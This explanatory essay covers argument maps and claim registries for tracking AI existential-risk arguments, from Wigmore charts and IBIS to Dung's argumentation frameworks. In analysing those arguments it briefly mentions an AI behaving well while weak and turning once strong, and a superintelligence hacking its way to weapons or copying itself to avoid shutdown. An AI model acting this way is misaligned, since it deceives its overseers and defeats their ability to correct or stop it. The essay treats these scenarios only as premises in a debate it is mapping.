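# Argument maps and claim registries for tracking AI risk arguments over time

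## What argument maps and claim registries are, and where they came from

An argument map is a diagram, or a text with a fixed layout, that shows which claims support or attack which others. A claim is a statement that a person can separately accept, reject or assign a probability to. It supports another claim if it gives a reason to accept it, and attacks it if it gives a reason to reject it. Lawyers, designers and logic teachers have drawn such maps for over a century. People who study the risks of advanced AI started using them more recently. In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the main hypotheses in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

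A claim registry stores similar material in a database. Each claim has its own entry, with an identifier, a wording, sources, dates and a history of changes. A dependency graph uses arrows to show which claims or forecasts people must reconsider when another one changes. In practice these tools overlap. A registry with links between its entries contains a map, and a map's arrows, which run from premise to conclusion, also serve as a rough dependency graph.

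### A small example

Suppose someone writes: "Within ten years or so companies may be running AI agents for weeks at a time, with aims that nobody intended and nobody spotted, and testing may not save us." Taken apart, this invented argument contains six claims:

- **C1:** Developers will build AI systems able to act alone for weeks by 2035.
- **C2:** Some of these systems will have goals their developers did not intend.
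- **C3:** Developers will deploy such systems without noticing.
- **K:** Such a system acts at scale against its operators' wishes.
- **O:** Pre-release testing will catch these systems.
- **R:** Test results do not carry over to real use.

C1, C2 and C3 support K only when taken together, which logicians call a linked argument. A reader who rejects C2 therefore gets no support for K from C1 and C3. The prose sentence could also be read as giving three separate reasons to worry, and it doesn't make clear what role the remark about testing plays. On the map, O attacks only C3, so someone persuaded by O can still believe C1 and C2. R attacks O. Refuting R would restore O as an objection, but would not by itself show that C3 is false, because testing might fail for some other reason. If two people agree about everything except R, then R is a crux, meaning a claim they disagree about and whose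 resolution would bring their conclusions closer together.

Unlike the picture, a registry keeps each wording of a claim with its date. If C1 had "days" in one article and "weeks" in a later one, a reader without a registry would notice the change only by comparing the two. A registry also keeps the claim's provenance, meaning where it came from and what evidence it rests on. If the date in C1 moves from 2035 to 2045, anyone following the arrows of the dependency graph can see that K needs to be rechecked and R does not.

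### From courtroom charts to computers

Van Gelder (2009), in *Earliest argument map*, reports that people in the field generally trace argument maps to a tree diagram in Richard Whately's textbook *Elements of Logic*, first published in 1826, though he finds it implausible that nobody drew one earlier. Whately's tree was a template with slots for premises and a conclusion, and didn't map a real argument.

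Charts of large, real bodies of argument came from the law. *Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000) describes the scheme that the American law professor John Henry Wigmore published in 1913 for analysing trial evidence. Each numbered shape on a chart stands for an alleged fact, and a separate key list gives the wording. Squares stand for testimony, and arrows run upward from evidence to what it helps prove. Objections go to the left of the fact they weaken, and replies to the right.

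One of Wigmore's sample charts covers the trial of a man named Umilian for the murder of Jedrusik. The prosecution wants to show that Umilian felt a murderous desire for revenge. As support, the chart cites a letter Jedrusik wrote to a priest, falsely accusing Umilian of intended bigamy in order to stop Umilian's wedding. The objection, on the left, is that the wedding took place anyway, so the grudge should have faded. The reply, on the right, is that the two men remained in daily contact, so Umilian must have stayed resentful. O and R in the AI example follow the same pattern of objection and reply.

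A Wigmore chart shows what the analyst believes and how he came to believe it. Wigmore wrote that it "need not show us what our belief ought to be". Goodwin, who has taught the method, finds that it works well when the question is whether X did it. It works badly against a rival story that explains the same facts, such as "Y did it, and framed X", because the charter must repeat the same long objection beside every piece of testimony. Both situations arise in arguments about AI. O is a local objection. But someone who expects AI to arrive as a collection of narrow services, with no long-running agents, has a rival story. That person would object to C1, C2 and C3 for a single reason, and a tree of boxes has no natural place to put it.

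Size was another difficulty. Goodwin once received a chart with 613 numbered propositions, and mentions a student's chart that was 37 feet long. Wigmore gave no rule for deciding what to leave out. His book had almost no influence for decades. The evidence theorist David Schum came across it in a library basement in the late 1960s and became its advocate, but he and Tillers later objected that Wigmore's theory works only in "a relatively stationary world", where the evidence and the facts in dispute stay constant. This seriously limits its use for following an argument over years.

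In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a layout for arguments that shows what justifies the step from reason to conclusion. Buckingham Shum describes it in *The Roots of Computer Supported Argument Visualization*, using Toulmin's own example. The datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the claim is that Harry is a British subject. The warrant connecting them is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Statutes back the warrant, and a rebuttal lists exceptions, such as both of Harry's parents being aliens. Monroe Beardsley's textbook diagrams of 1950 had no place for a warrant. Reed, Walton and Macagno point out in *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence* that the arrow from reason to conclusion in Beardsley's diagrams receives no support of its own, as though nobody could dispute it.

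Wigmore considered writing warrants down but, with rare exceptions, decided against it. He thought nothing would be gained, because the court would only have to judge the general rule instead of the particular inference. The AI example suggests that leaving warrants out loses too much. The warrant behind K would be something like this: if a system has unintended goals that nobody has noticed, and it can work alone for weeks, it will act on those goals at scale and against its operators' wishes. A person could accept C1, C2 and C3 and still reject that warrant because they think most unintended goals would be harmless. Wigmore would have added this doubt to the chart as an objection to the inference, which also works if somebody thinks of it.

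Computer-based argument mapping began as a proposal. In a 1962 report, the engineer Douglas Engelbart imagined a system that would show an argument's statements on one screen and a network of numbered nodes on another. Users could define their own types of links and magnify the part they were inspecting while keeping the rest in view.

Another starting point was design and planning. The design theorist Horst Rittel had called some problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems, which people understand well enough to analyse by established methods. Kunz and Rittel's *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970) addressed how to record discussions of problems. According to an abstract reproduced on CogNexus, a website about wicked problems, their issue-based information systems (IBIS) support planning and political decisions. *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988) describes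 the structure of IBIS. Each issue is a question with alternative positions, and arguments support or object to a position or another argument. New issues that arise during the discussion are handled the same way.

An IBIS user begins with an open question, whereas Wigmore and Toulmin begin with a conclusion that somebody wants to establish. For example, "Will testing before release find unintended goals?" would be an issue, with yes and no as positions and R as an argument for no. This form is probably more natural for a group that has not made up its mind. It is less useful for finding out which premises K depends on, because one issue may lead to another without either being a premise of anything.

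### Horn's maps and what followed

The nearest ancestor of an AI risk map is a set of printed sheets mapping the debate over whether machines can think. In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate* (Horn, 1998) imagines Turing returning to ask how the argument stands. Nobody could have told him without reading some 300 journals and books, so Horn's team mapped more than 800 claims, rebuttals and counter-rebuttals made by almost 400 scholars over 48 years.

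Each claim box contains a short summary that stays close to the author's words, and each arrow is labeled "supported by", "disputed by" or "interpreted as". Horn acknowledges that these labels are loose. "Supported by" covers evidence, thought experiments, extensions, qualifications and working computer models, and the arrows mainly show the reader where to look next. This works for an overview but is too loose for a dependency graph, because someone who gives up a claim that "supports" another in this sense may not have to change anything else.

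Horn also wrote down rules for what went into the map, and some of them resemble those of a claim registry. Each claim stays as its author published it, even if he has since changed his mind in private. If he publishes the change, the new claim goes on the map with a note of the switch. When several people had made the same argument, the team used the earliest or best-known version. Horn left out arguments from newsgroups and electronic forums because he considered them too ephemeral. He also left out tentative arguments, comparing them to a road that "may exist", which cartographers rarely draw. Much of the argument about AI risk has appeared in heavily hedged blog and forum posts, so these two rules would have kept a good part of it off the map.

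The sheets include no verdict, which frustrated students and scholars, and many asked Horn what the answer was. Horn quotes a graduate student who believed the maps would have saved 500 hours of first-year reading, which is encouraging but only one person's guess.

Software had by then begun to replace paper. In the 1980s, a program called gIBIS implemented Kunz and Rittel's scheme, and its makers later developed it into Compendium. Looking back on that work, Buckingham Shum, Selvin and Sierhuis concluded that good software was necessary but that the human factors needed closer attention. Araucaria, which Reed and Glenn Rowe built in 2001, let an analyst highlight statements in a text and join them into a diagram. *Visualizing Internetworked Argumentation* (Buckingham Shum, Uren and colleagues, 2002) outlined a project, inspired by Engelbart and the pioneers of hypertext, to take scholarly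 argument "beyond prose". The project's networked form makes it a plausible forerunner of the claim registry. Public sites followed, including Debategraph in 2008 and later Kialo, where users post short claims for and against a thesis, and Arbital, where readers could attach probabilities to claims about AI alignment.

### Why arguments about AI risk invite such tools

In January 2019 Richard Ngo came home from a conference on beneficial AI struck by how much attendees' reasons for caring about safety varied. He had taken the different lines of thought for facets of one idea. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, counted at least six distinct serious arguments, where "distinct" means that a person can believe any one of them without believing the others:

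- **Maximisers.** A superintelligent system will behave as if it maximises some function, nobody can write down one that captures human values, and the system will gain power too quickly for anyone to correct it.
- **Target loading.** Even if people knew exactly what they wanted such a system to do, nobody knows how to build one that actually tries to do it.
- **Prosaic alignment.** AI built without any breakthrough in the understanding of intelligence comes to run most of the economy. Whoever slows down to align it loses to competitors, and humans gradually lose the ability to correct it.
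- **Human safety.** No human being is safe with absolute power over the long run, so an AI that faithfully carried out even an altruist's values could still produce a bad future.
- **Misuse and vulnerabilities.** Catastrophe can follow even if AI always does what its users intend, through new weapons, stable totalitarianism, hacking or plain bugs.
- **Large impacts.** General AI will change the world so much that it is worth finding out how to steer the change.

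C2 in the invented example is close to target loading. Refuting C2 would answer K but leave misuse untouched, yet in conversation it is easy to treat an objection to one of these arguments as an objection to "AI risk" as a whole. Ngo adds that most of the six arguments grew out of the maximiser argument or build on it in some way. But an argument can grow out of another without depending on it. A registry should therefore record where a claim came from separately from what it now rests on. Otherwise, a refutation of the original argument will look like a refutation of every argument that came from it.

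Ngo was uneasy about the number of arguments. More arguments for a conclusion normally make it more likely, but one strong argument outweighs many weak ones. He wrote that when a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, that is a warning sign of motivated thinking, and it is worse when nobody is clear about which assumptions the arguments share. He also gave a counterargument, a comparison he credits to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, a person might have feared them for four quite different reasons: deliberate use, accidental use, a runaway chain reaction or political instability. Ngo supposed that there were other reasons, credible at the time, which seem silly now, but the overall concern was still sound.

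In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) traced how the arguments changed. He starts with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which he reads as focusing on the alignment problem, assuming that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, and concluding that an existential catastrophe is likely. Three steps in the argument depend on the assumed jump and would need new support without it: that one system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that developers could not fix alignment by trial and error, and that a system might behave well while weak and turn on people once strong, with no earlier, clumsier attempts to warn them.

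Newer arguments dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still saw misalignment as the source of danger, but argued that human values could lose influence even if progress were gradual. Others set alignment aside and pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes values. Adamczewski found these arguments less detailed than Bostrom's, and the risks unrelated to alignment rarely existential in scale. On his account, the conclusion changed along with the reasons, in several cases to a weaker one, so the shift isn't simply a case of what Ngo warned about, people defending a fixed belief with whatever arguments they can find.

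It is harder to tell how much anyone had changed their mind. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* suggested that people who mainly feared misuse surely existed in 2010, and that the change was in whether the community counted them as members. The commenter also noted that one early worry, about whether a system's values stay stable when it modifies itself, never depended on a sudden jump, while the newer worry about arms races does depend on people expecting one. Dated entries showing who held which claim, and on what grounds, would do much to settle this. Nobody had kept them, so Adamczewski had to ask which arguments actually motivated people.

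The arguments have kept changing. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published a long interview with Garfinkel, who had supplied many of the ideas in Adamczewski's post, about Bostrom's case and what smooth progress would imply for it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analysed the objections philosophically in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne regard the exact force of another premise, instrumental convergence, as unsettled. This is the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as power and resources. They are sympathetic to the point that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, much as a state can seek power without obliterating its rivals. On a map of the invented example, that dispute would attach to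 the step from C1, C2 and C3 to K and would not challenge the three premises themselves.

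## Turning written arguments into separate claims

Published arguments are harder to split into claims than invented examples, whose writers already know what the parts are. Mapping a published argument means finding its claims, splitting those that say several things at once, settling what the words mean, adding whatever the author took for granted, and checking whether somebody else has already made the same claims. All of this takes judgment, and two careful people will often end up with different lists.

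### Splitting compound claims and fixing terms

Swoboda and colleagues restated three arguments that critics have made in the popular media against worrying about existential risk from AI. The first, which they call the Distraction Argument, has two premises. One is that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The other premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

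Swoboda and colleagues test the two premises by asking three questions about each of four effects: does it exist, did talk about existential risk cause it, and would it distract anyone from present harms? The twelve answers differ. For example, funding for generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they find no evidence that talk about existential risk caused the rise, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. A map with a single box for the first premise would show that somebody disputed it, but not that the dispute was about the cause.

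A statement contains at least two claims if a sensible person could accept one part of it and reject another. Grammar is only a rough guide to how many claims a statement contains. "Companies will cut corners on testing because their rivals are close behind" contains three: that companies will cut corners, that rivals are close behind, and that the second explains the first. "If rivals are close behind, companies will cut corners" is a single claim, and splitting it would attribute to the author two claims she never made.

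Splitting an argument into claims doesn't help if people use the words in those claims differently. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably, and defined existential risk as human extinction. They acknowledge that the philosophical literature also counts permanent collapse and dystopias from which humanity can't recover. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, covers extinction and also outcomes that drastically limit human influence over the long-run future. So "AI poses an existential risk" is a different claim under each definition, and someone who expects AI to push humans aside permanently without killing them would accept the AI Impacts version but might reject the one used by Swoboda and colleagues.

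A term can also be so broad that nobody could deny the claim. Swoboda and colleagues' second argument, the Argument from Human Frailty, starts from the premise that AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human limitations. As a possible counterexample, they describe scattered researchers who each act reasonably but whose results combine into something dangerous. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a human frailty. But then every harm from any technology involves human frailty, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do about AI.

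### Supplying what the author left out

An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had five annotators look for enthymemes in 1,482 tweets about immigration and COVID-19. Annotators had to name the pattern of reasoning, write down the rule it relies on, and add premises until the conclusion followed logically. In one tweet, the writer tells someone who mandated a vaccine that they should go to jail. The pattern is a moral judgment, and the missing premise is that imposing the mandate was wrong.

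A reconstructed argument needs more than validity. As Pastor and Oostdijk note, anyone can make any argument valid by adding the sentence "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". The second premise of the Distraction Argument is such a sentence, and it doesn't explain why the conclusion follows. The critics seem to assume that attention and money are limited, so whatever goes to future risks is lost to present ones. Swoboda and colleagues address this assumption when they object that attention is not always zero-sum, but they don't include it among their numbered premises. It should have its own box on a map because evidence bears on it directly. Swoboda and colleagues cite search trends and funding which suggest that interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady.

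An analyst who supplies a missing premise risks creating a straw man by adding something the author never meant and then refuting it. People don't agree very well on where the gaps are, either. Pastor and Oostdijk measured agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme and got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In an older study they cite, by Boltužić and Šnajder, people wrote out premises to connect pairs of claims, and their wordings overlapped by only 32%. That figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, since two people can word the same premise differently. Still, a registry should record who supplied a premise, so that readers don't mistake the analyst's addition for the author's view.

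### One argument taken apart

The third argument is the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which Swoboda and colleagues assembled from statements by several people. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer is simple: "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would recognise that it depended on people for energy and computer chips, and would therefore try to preserve humanity. They argued that it could take over only once the economy was fully automated, which leaves many chances to change course. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?", and suggested that they would then turn the computers off.

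Restated, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI that threatens humanity could come about only by passing several checkpoints.
2. These include building it at all, giving up control over the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene and prevent or reduce the danger.

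The conclusion is that people have the ability to prevent the threat by making appropriate decisions at these points.

Numbering the premises makes it easier to see where an objection applies. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could hack its way to weapons without anybody granting it access. This counts against premise 1, because the system would not have to pass that checkpoint. They also reply that it could copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off, which counts against premise 3.

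Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, more promising. But they say that at this checkpoint premise 3 implicitly assumes that people can recognise when they are about to build something dangerous, and that they will cooperate to stop everyone from building it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first assumption because AI models have shown abilities that were difficult to predict, and the second because no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. An argument map should split premise 3 into at least two claims here, because better testing would help people recognise the danger but wouldn't help them cooperate.

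The restatement also loses things. Swoboda and colleagues say that they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and don't attribute the premises to particular people, which is reasonable when the aim is to evaluate a line of thought. For a registry the losses matter:

- Richards and his co-authors gave a reason why the AI itself would want people alive. In the restatement this has turned into a decision for people, about whether to give up control over resources.
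- Schmidt had actually mentioned noticing the danger. The numbered premises omit it, and the evaluation then brings something close to it back as an unstated assumption.
- Pinker's remark concerns only the first checkpoint and Schmidt's only the last. Someone who shows that the off switch won't work has answered Schmidt and not Pinker. Schmidt, moreover, said in 2023 that AI does pose an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use.

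The conclusion has changed too. Schmidt suggested that people *would* notice and act, but the restated conclusion is only that they can. Many people who worry about AI would accept this weaker claim. Swoboda and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio and others, who wrote that there is a responsible path "if we have the wisdom to take it". A map that recorded only the restated conclusion would show agreement where there is a serious dispute.

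### When two authors make the same claim

AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* is a spreadsheet that matches claims across 14 sources from 2008 to 2023, including papers, blog posts and shared Google documents. Some entries are steps in an argument, and others are items in a list of safety problems. AI Impacts warns that the matches are inexact and that readers should treat matched entries as closely related concepts.

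That last difference causes the most trouble for a map. "Reward hacking", for example, names a problem in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Nobody can accept or reject a name, so it becomes a claim only when somebody adds which systems will do this and with what result. Inexact matches also can't be chained. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A and C may still be far apart, so an objection to one shouldn't automatically count against the other.

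AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives each argument a short summary, usually in numbered steps, followed by selected counterarguments. Eight of the ten entries also name people who have "favorably discussed" the argument. This format is easier to use than the spreadsheet because each argument has a single wording that a reader can challenge.

The attributions are less reliable. According to a footnote, Nathan Young gives an 80% probability that each person would have endorsed the argument at the time of the quotation. The list contains 20 attributions, so by his estimate about four are wrong. Correct attributions can also hide differences between people's arguments. Bostrom and Christiano are both listed under the first argument, about competent AI agents with goals that conflict with human welfare. The summary fits both of them because it doesn't mention how quickly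 capabilities improve, but on Adamczewski's reading only Bostrom's case relied on a sudden jump in capabilities.

AI Impacts' own wording changed as well. The earlier list, last edited in June 2024 and marked as work in progress, has eleven arguments, and several of them differ from their later counterparts:

| June 2024 draft | Later list | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The systems' overall goals "may tend to be bad" | Humans won't figure out how to give systems compatible goals | A possibility has become a prediction |
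| There is "some chance" that the future goes against human welfare | AIs will control the future in ways at odds with human welfare | The hedge has gone |
| AI systems will also take decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulation | No equivalent step | One premise fewer |
| Separate arguments about destructive technology, lone actors and accidents | One argument about catastrophic tools | Three entries have become one |

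The last row shows what can be lost in merging. The draft's argument about lone actors is that destroying humanity has so far required the labour of many people, most of whom would refuse, and that AI could do the work instead. The later entry is about AI speeding up the development of dangerous technologies and widening access to them. One of its counterarguments is that technologies capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon. That is a fair reply to the merged argument, but it leaves the point about labour largely unanswered, and that point no longer has its own entry.

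AI Impacts concedes that a "line of reasoning" is a vague construct and that other people might treat some of the ten as equivalent. Single claims can be compared more strictly. If any evidence could count against one claim without counting against the other, the two should stay separate, perhaps with a note that they are close.

### Wording by committee: Kialo

On Kialo, users suggest revisions to one another's claims, and the debate's moderators accept or reject them. In *Learning From Revisions*, Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth (2021) collected 124,312 unique claims and 210,222 pairs of earlier and later versions from 1,628 debates. Moderators had labeled about three quarters of the pairs with a reason for the change. Of the labeled revisions, 42% were clarifications, 39% corrected spelling or grammar, and 12% added or corrected links to sources.

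Fewer than 1% carried the label "changed meaning", but this is a poor measure of how often meanings change, because the researchers had removed pairs whose two versions were too dissimilar. They wanted to compare versions of the same claim. Some of the remaining edits also change more than their labels indicate. One edit labelled as a clarification changed "Dogs can help disabled people function better" to say that dogs help them "navigate the world better", which is narrower. Another, labelled as a spelling and grammar correction, replaced "African American soldiers" with "Black soldiers". A counterargument written against the old wording may not apply to the new one.

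Most revisions seem to improve the text. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 315 pairs and found the later version better in 93% of them. They also compared the revisions with 15 aspects of argument quality and concluded that Kialo's editors mainly improve a claim's form, so a revised claim can be clearly worded and have a working link but still be false.

Skitalinskaya and colleagues also trained language models to pick the better of two versions of a claim. The best model was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 61% for always choosing the longer version. It scored 89.3% on edits to links, 69.7% on clarifications and 57.3% on changes of meaning, which are the edits a registry most needs to catch. In *To Revise or Not to Revise*, Skitalinskaya and Wachsmuth (2023) set a harder task, in which models saw a single claim and had to decide whether it still needed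 revision. Their best model scored 67.1%, or 68.6% when it also saw the claim above it in the debate.

These results come from models that are long out of date, and newer results don't settle how well current systems would do. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes the same Kialo data in a large set of tests. It gives separate results for three open-weight models, none of which was a leading system in 2026 or had special training on the task. The best score was 0.606 for picking the better version and 0.484 for spotting claims that need work. These scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance over the possible answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the older percentages. One model was strongly biased towards answering "better" rather than "worse", which it did in 89% of cases across three tests that involved comparing two texts.

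### How finely to split, and how far people agree

People agree well on where the parts of an argument begin and end, but less well on how those parts relate. In *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025), annotators marked up 226 Chinese student essays. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.95 on the boundaries of each unit and 0.68 on the relations between units. Like alpha, kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

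The wording of claims is even less reliable. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), annotators agreed in 93% of shared cases on how many claims a sentence contained. Agreement was 0.64 on the subject of the claim and 0.46 on the predicate (what the claim says about its subject), though both figures are imprecise because the sample was small. Complex sentences with several claims caused much of the difficulty with subjects and objects, which is a reason to split sentences into separate claims before refining the wording.

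Some of the measured disagreement needn't worry anyone building a registry. In *Swiss4Arg*, Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues (2026) had twelve students label passages from official Swiss voting brochures in four languages as main points, reasons for those points, or neither. The brochures are tidy texts that already separate arguments for and against, but all twelve students agreed on only about 30% of passages, and alpha was 0.548. Most of the confusion was between points and reasons.

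But a statement can be both a conclusion and a reason. In the invented example, K is the conclusion of C1, C2 and C3, and could also be a reason for regulating AI. A registry can record which statements support which without labelling each one as a conclusion or a reason. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a study of contributions to citizen consultations, agreement measured by F1 was 0.52 for statements and 0.61 for premises, and rose to 0.78 when the researchers treated the two as one category. People still disagree about the links, and alpha was 0.623 when Conrad and colleagues asked what each passage supported or attacked.

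Annotators can agree much less when the questions are more detailed. In *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025), annotators compared arguments from opposite sides of a topic. When they judged whether two arguments fully agreed, partly agreed or disagreed, alpha was 0.64. When they judged whether the two writers would agree about each of ten concepts, alpha fell to 0.03, barely better than chance. The arguments probably didn't contain enough information to answer the second set of questions, so the annotators had to rely on their own assumptions.

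Broad claims hide disagreements, as the first premise of the Distraction Argument did, but splitting them into narrower claims makes more work for the mapmaker. Six claims form 15 pairs that might need a link, and splitting each claim into three raises that number to 153. Most of those pairs will have no link, but someone still has to check them. Narrower claims are also more likely to duplicate ones already in the registry.

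It seems sensible to start with fairly broad claims and split one when somebody accepts part of it and rejects the rest. The premise about hype and investment can be split immediately, because investment did rise but people can dispute the cause. C1, about AI systems able to act alone for weeks, can stay whole until someone accepts all of it except the date.

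## Linking claims, and working out what falls when one is withdrawn

When somebody withdraws a claim, the links on the map determine which other claims must also be withdrawn. But an arrow marked only "supports" or "attacks" doesn't show whether premises support a conclusion only as a group, or whether an objection targets a premise, a conclusion or the step between them.

### Premises that work together and premises that work alone

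In the invented example, C1 (AI systems able to act alone for weeks), C2 (unintended goals) and C3 (deployment without noticing) support K (action at scale against the operators' wishes) only together. If a mapmaker drew a separate arrow from each claim to K, a reader who rejects C2 would see two remaining reasons for K, when in fact there are none.

The opposite mistake removes support that should remain. If a map made the case for AI safety work depend on all six of Ngo's arguments together, refuting the one about maximisers would seem to refute the whole case.

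Premises that work together have the logical form "if C1 and C2 and C3, then K", and premises that work alone have the form "if A or B, then K". A claim can have both sorts of support. Suppose the map also contains M, the claim that some developers will knowingly deploy systems with unintended goals to keep up with rivals. K then follows from C1, C2 and C3, and also from C1, C2 and M. If C3 is withdrawn, K is still supported by the argument that uses M, but if C2 is withdrawn, K loses both arguments because each depends on C2.

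A mapmaker can tell the two sorts apart by supposing that one premise is false and asking whether the rest still give any reason to accept the conclusion. This can go wrong when premises share a hidden assumption. If two teams audit a system's safety using the same set of tests, one flaw in the tests undermines both audits, even though they look like independent reasons to trust the system. The assumption that the tests are sound needs its own box beneath both audits.

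Attacks need similar care. Logicians call an attack on the step from premises to conclusion an undercut. For example, *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an unsigned commentary on a personal website, maps Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could threaten humanity. Müller and Cannon restate that argument and deny that it is valid, so the map attaches their objection to a node for the inference, not to a premise. In the running example, someone who thinks most unintended goals are harmless would object to K in the same way.

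The mapmaker also gave the same identifier to the inference in Bostrom's version and the inference in the restatement, so the objection counts against both. The two versions have different premises, but the mapmaker judged them "essentially the same". If that judgment is wrong, the map presents an objection to a different argument as an objection to Bostrom's.

### Which claims survive the attacks on them

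Once the attacks are on the map, a fixed procedure can work out which claims survive them. The standard method comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments together with a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. He deliberately ignored what the arguments contain. His main definitions are short:

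- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if the set contains an attacker for each of the argument's own attackers.
- A conflict-free set is admissible if every argument in it is acceptable with respect to that set. In other words, the set can answer every attack on its members.

A cautious reasoner should accept the grounded extension, which is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. It can be found by starting with S = ∅ and applying F repeatedly until the result stops changing, which always happens on a finite map.

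Dung's example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One says that his government can't negotiate because the other government doesn't recognise it. The other replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. The first answers that the other government is a terrorist government, which he takes to justify not recognising it. His opening argument and the reply attack each other, but nobody has answered the remark about terrorism, so F(∅) contains that remark alone. Because the remark attacks the reply, it defends the opening argument, and the grounded extension contains both of the first speaker's arguments. He wins because his last argument went unanswered, whether or not the accusation is true.

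The same procedure works on the running example, where O (pre-release testing will catch these systems) attacks C3, and R (test results do not carry over to real use) attacks O. It is easiest to follow as a labelling:

1. Nothing attacks R, so accept it.
2. An accepted claim, R, attacks O, so reject O.
3. O was the only attacker of C3, so accept C3.

In Dung's notation, F(∅) = {R}, F({R}) = {R, C3}, and a further step adds nothing. If R is withdrawn, nothing attacks O any more, so O is accepted and C3 is rejected, even though nobody has said anything new about whether developers will notice unintended goals.

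The result depends heavily on which way the arrows point. A person convinced that testing will catch these systems has to deny R, so the mapmaker could reasonably have drawn a second arrow from O back to R. With arrows in both directions, the procedure accepts neither claim and leaves C3 undecided. The one-way arrow makes more sense if R attacks the reason for believing O, such as good results in past tests, rather than O itself, but then the map should include that reason.

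K raises a different problem, because Dung's framework has attacks but no support. If K were added as a separate argument, nothing would attack it, and the procedure would accept it even after C3 had fallen. One fix is to treat "C1, C2 and C3, therefore K" as a single argument, so that an attack on C3 is an attack on the whole. *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments* defends this kind of approach, arguing that evaluating a debate properly requires looking at the structure of its arguments. It also questions purely abstract models, which seems right for maps of AI risk, where most of the detail is in the premises.

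### When two claims attack each other

Dung illustrates deadlock with a stock example about Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican. The two arguments attack each other, so F(∅) is empty and so is the grounded extension. But each argument on its own forms a preferred extension, which is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A cautious reasoner therefore leaves the question open, while a bolder one can defend either answer but not both.

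The unsigned commentary applies this kind of evaluation to a real dispute about AI. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that human-level AI will come, that it will lead to AI more intelligent than people (AI+), and that AI+ will lead to AI far more intelligent than itself. *The Singularity*, a companion page on the same website, sets out these three steps and notes that his timescales are generous, since "before long" allows for centuries. According to the commentary, the last step, Chalmers's "amplification premise", is the most contentious.

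There are four objections to it. AI+ might have no motive to build better AI, further improvements might become increasingly hard to find, somebody might prevent them, or resources might run out. The table shows how the result changed as the commentary added replies.

| Added to the map | Extensions | Amplification premise |
|---|---|---|
| The premise and the four objections, attacking each other | Two | Accepted in one, rejected in the other |
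| Chalmers's replies to all four objections | One | Accepted |
| An attack on one of his replies | One | Rejected |
| A counterattack by that reply | Two | Accepted in one, rejected in the other |

In the last two rows, the reply under attack is the proportionality thesis, which says roughly that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers uses it to answer the objection that improvements get harder. The argument against it is the "complexity brake", the idea that understanding intelligence gets more difficult the further research goes. The commentary suggests Chalmers might answer that the complexity brake is only another version of the objection he has already dealt with.

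The third row doesn't follow from the attacks described in the commentary alone. Without the proportionality thesis, the objection about harder improvements and the amplification premise would still attack each other, and both would be undecided. The single answer makes sense only if the premise also rests on the proportionality thesis, as it does in Chalmers's argument. The complexity brake then removes the premise's support as well as its defence.

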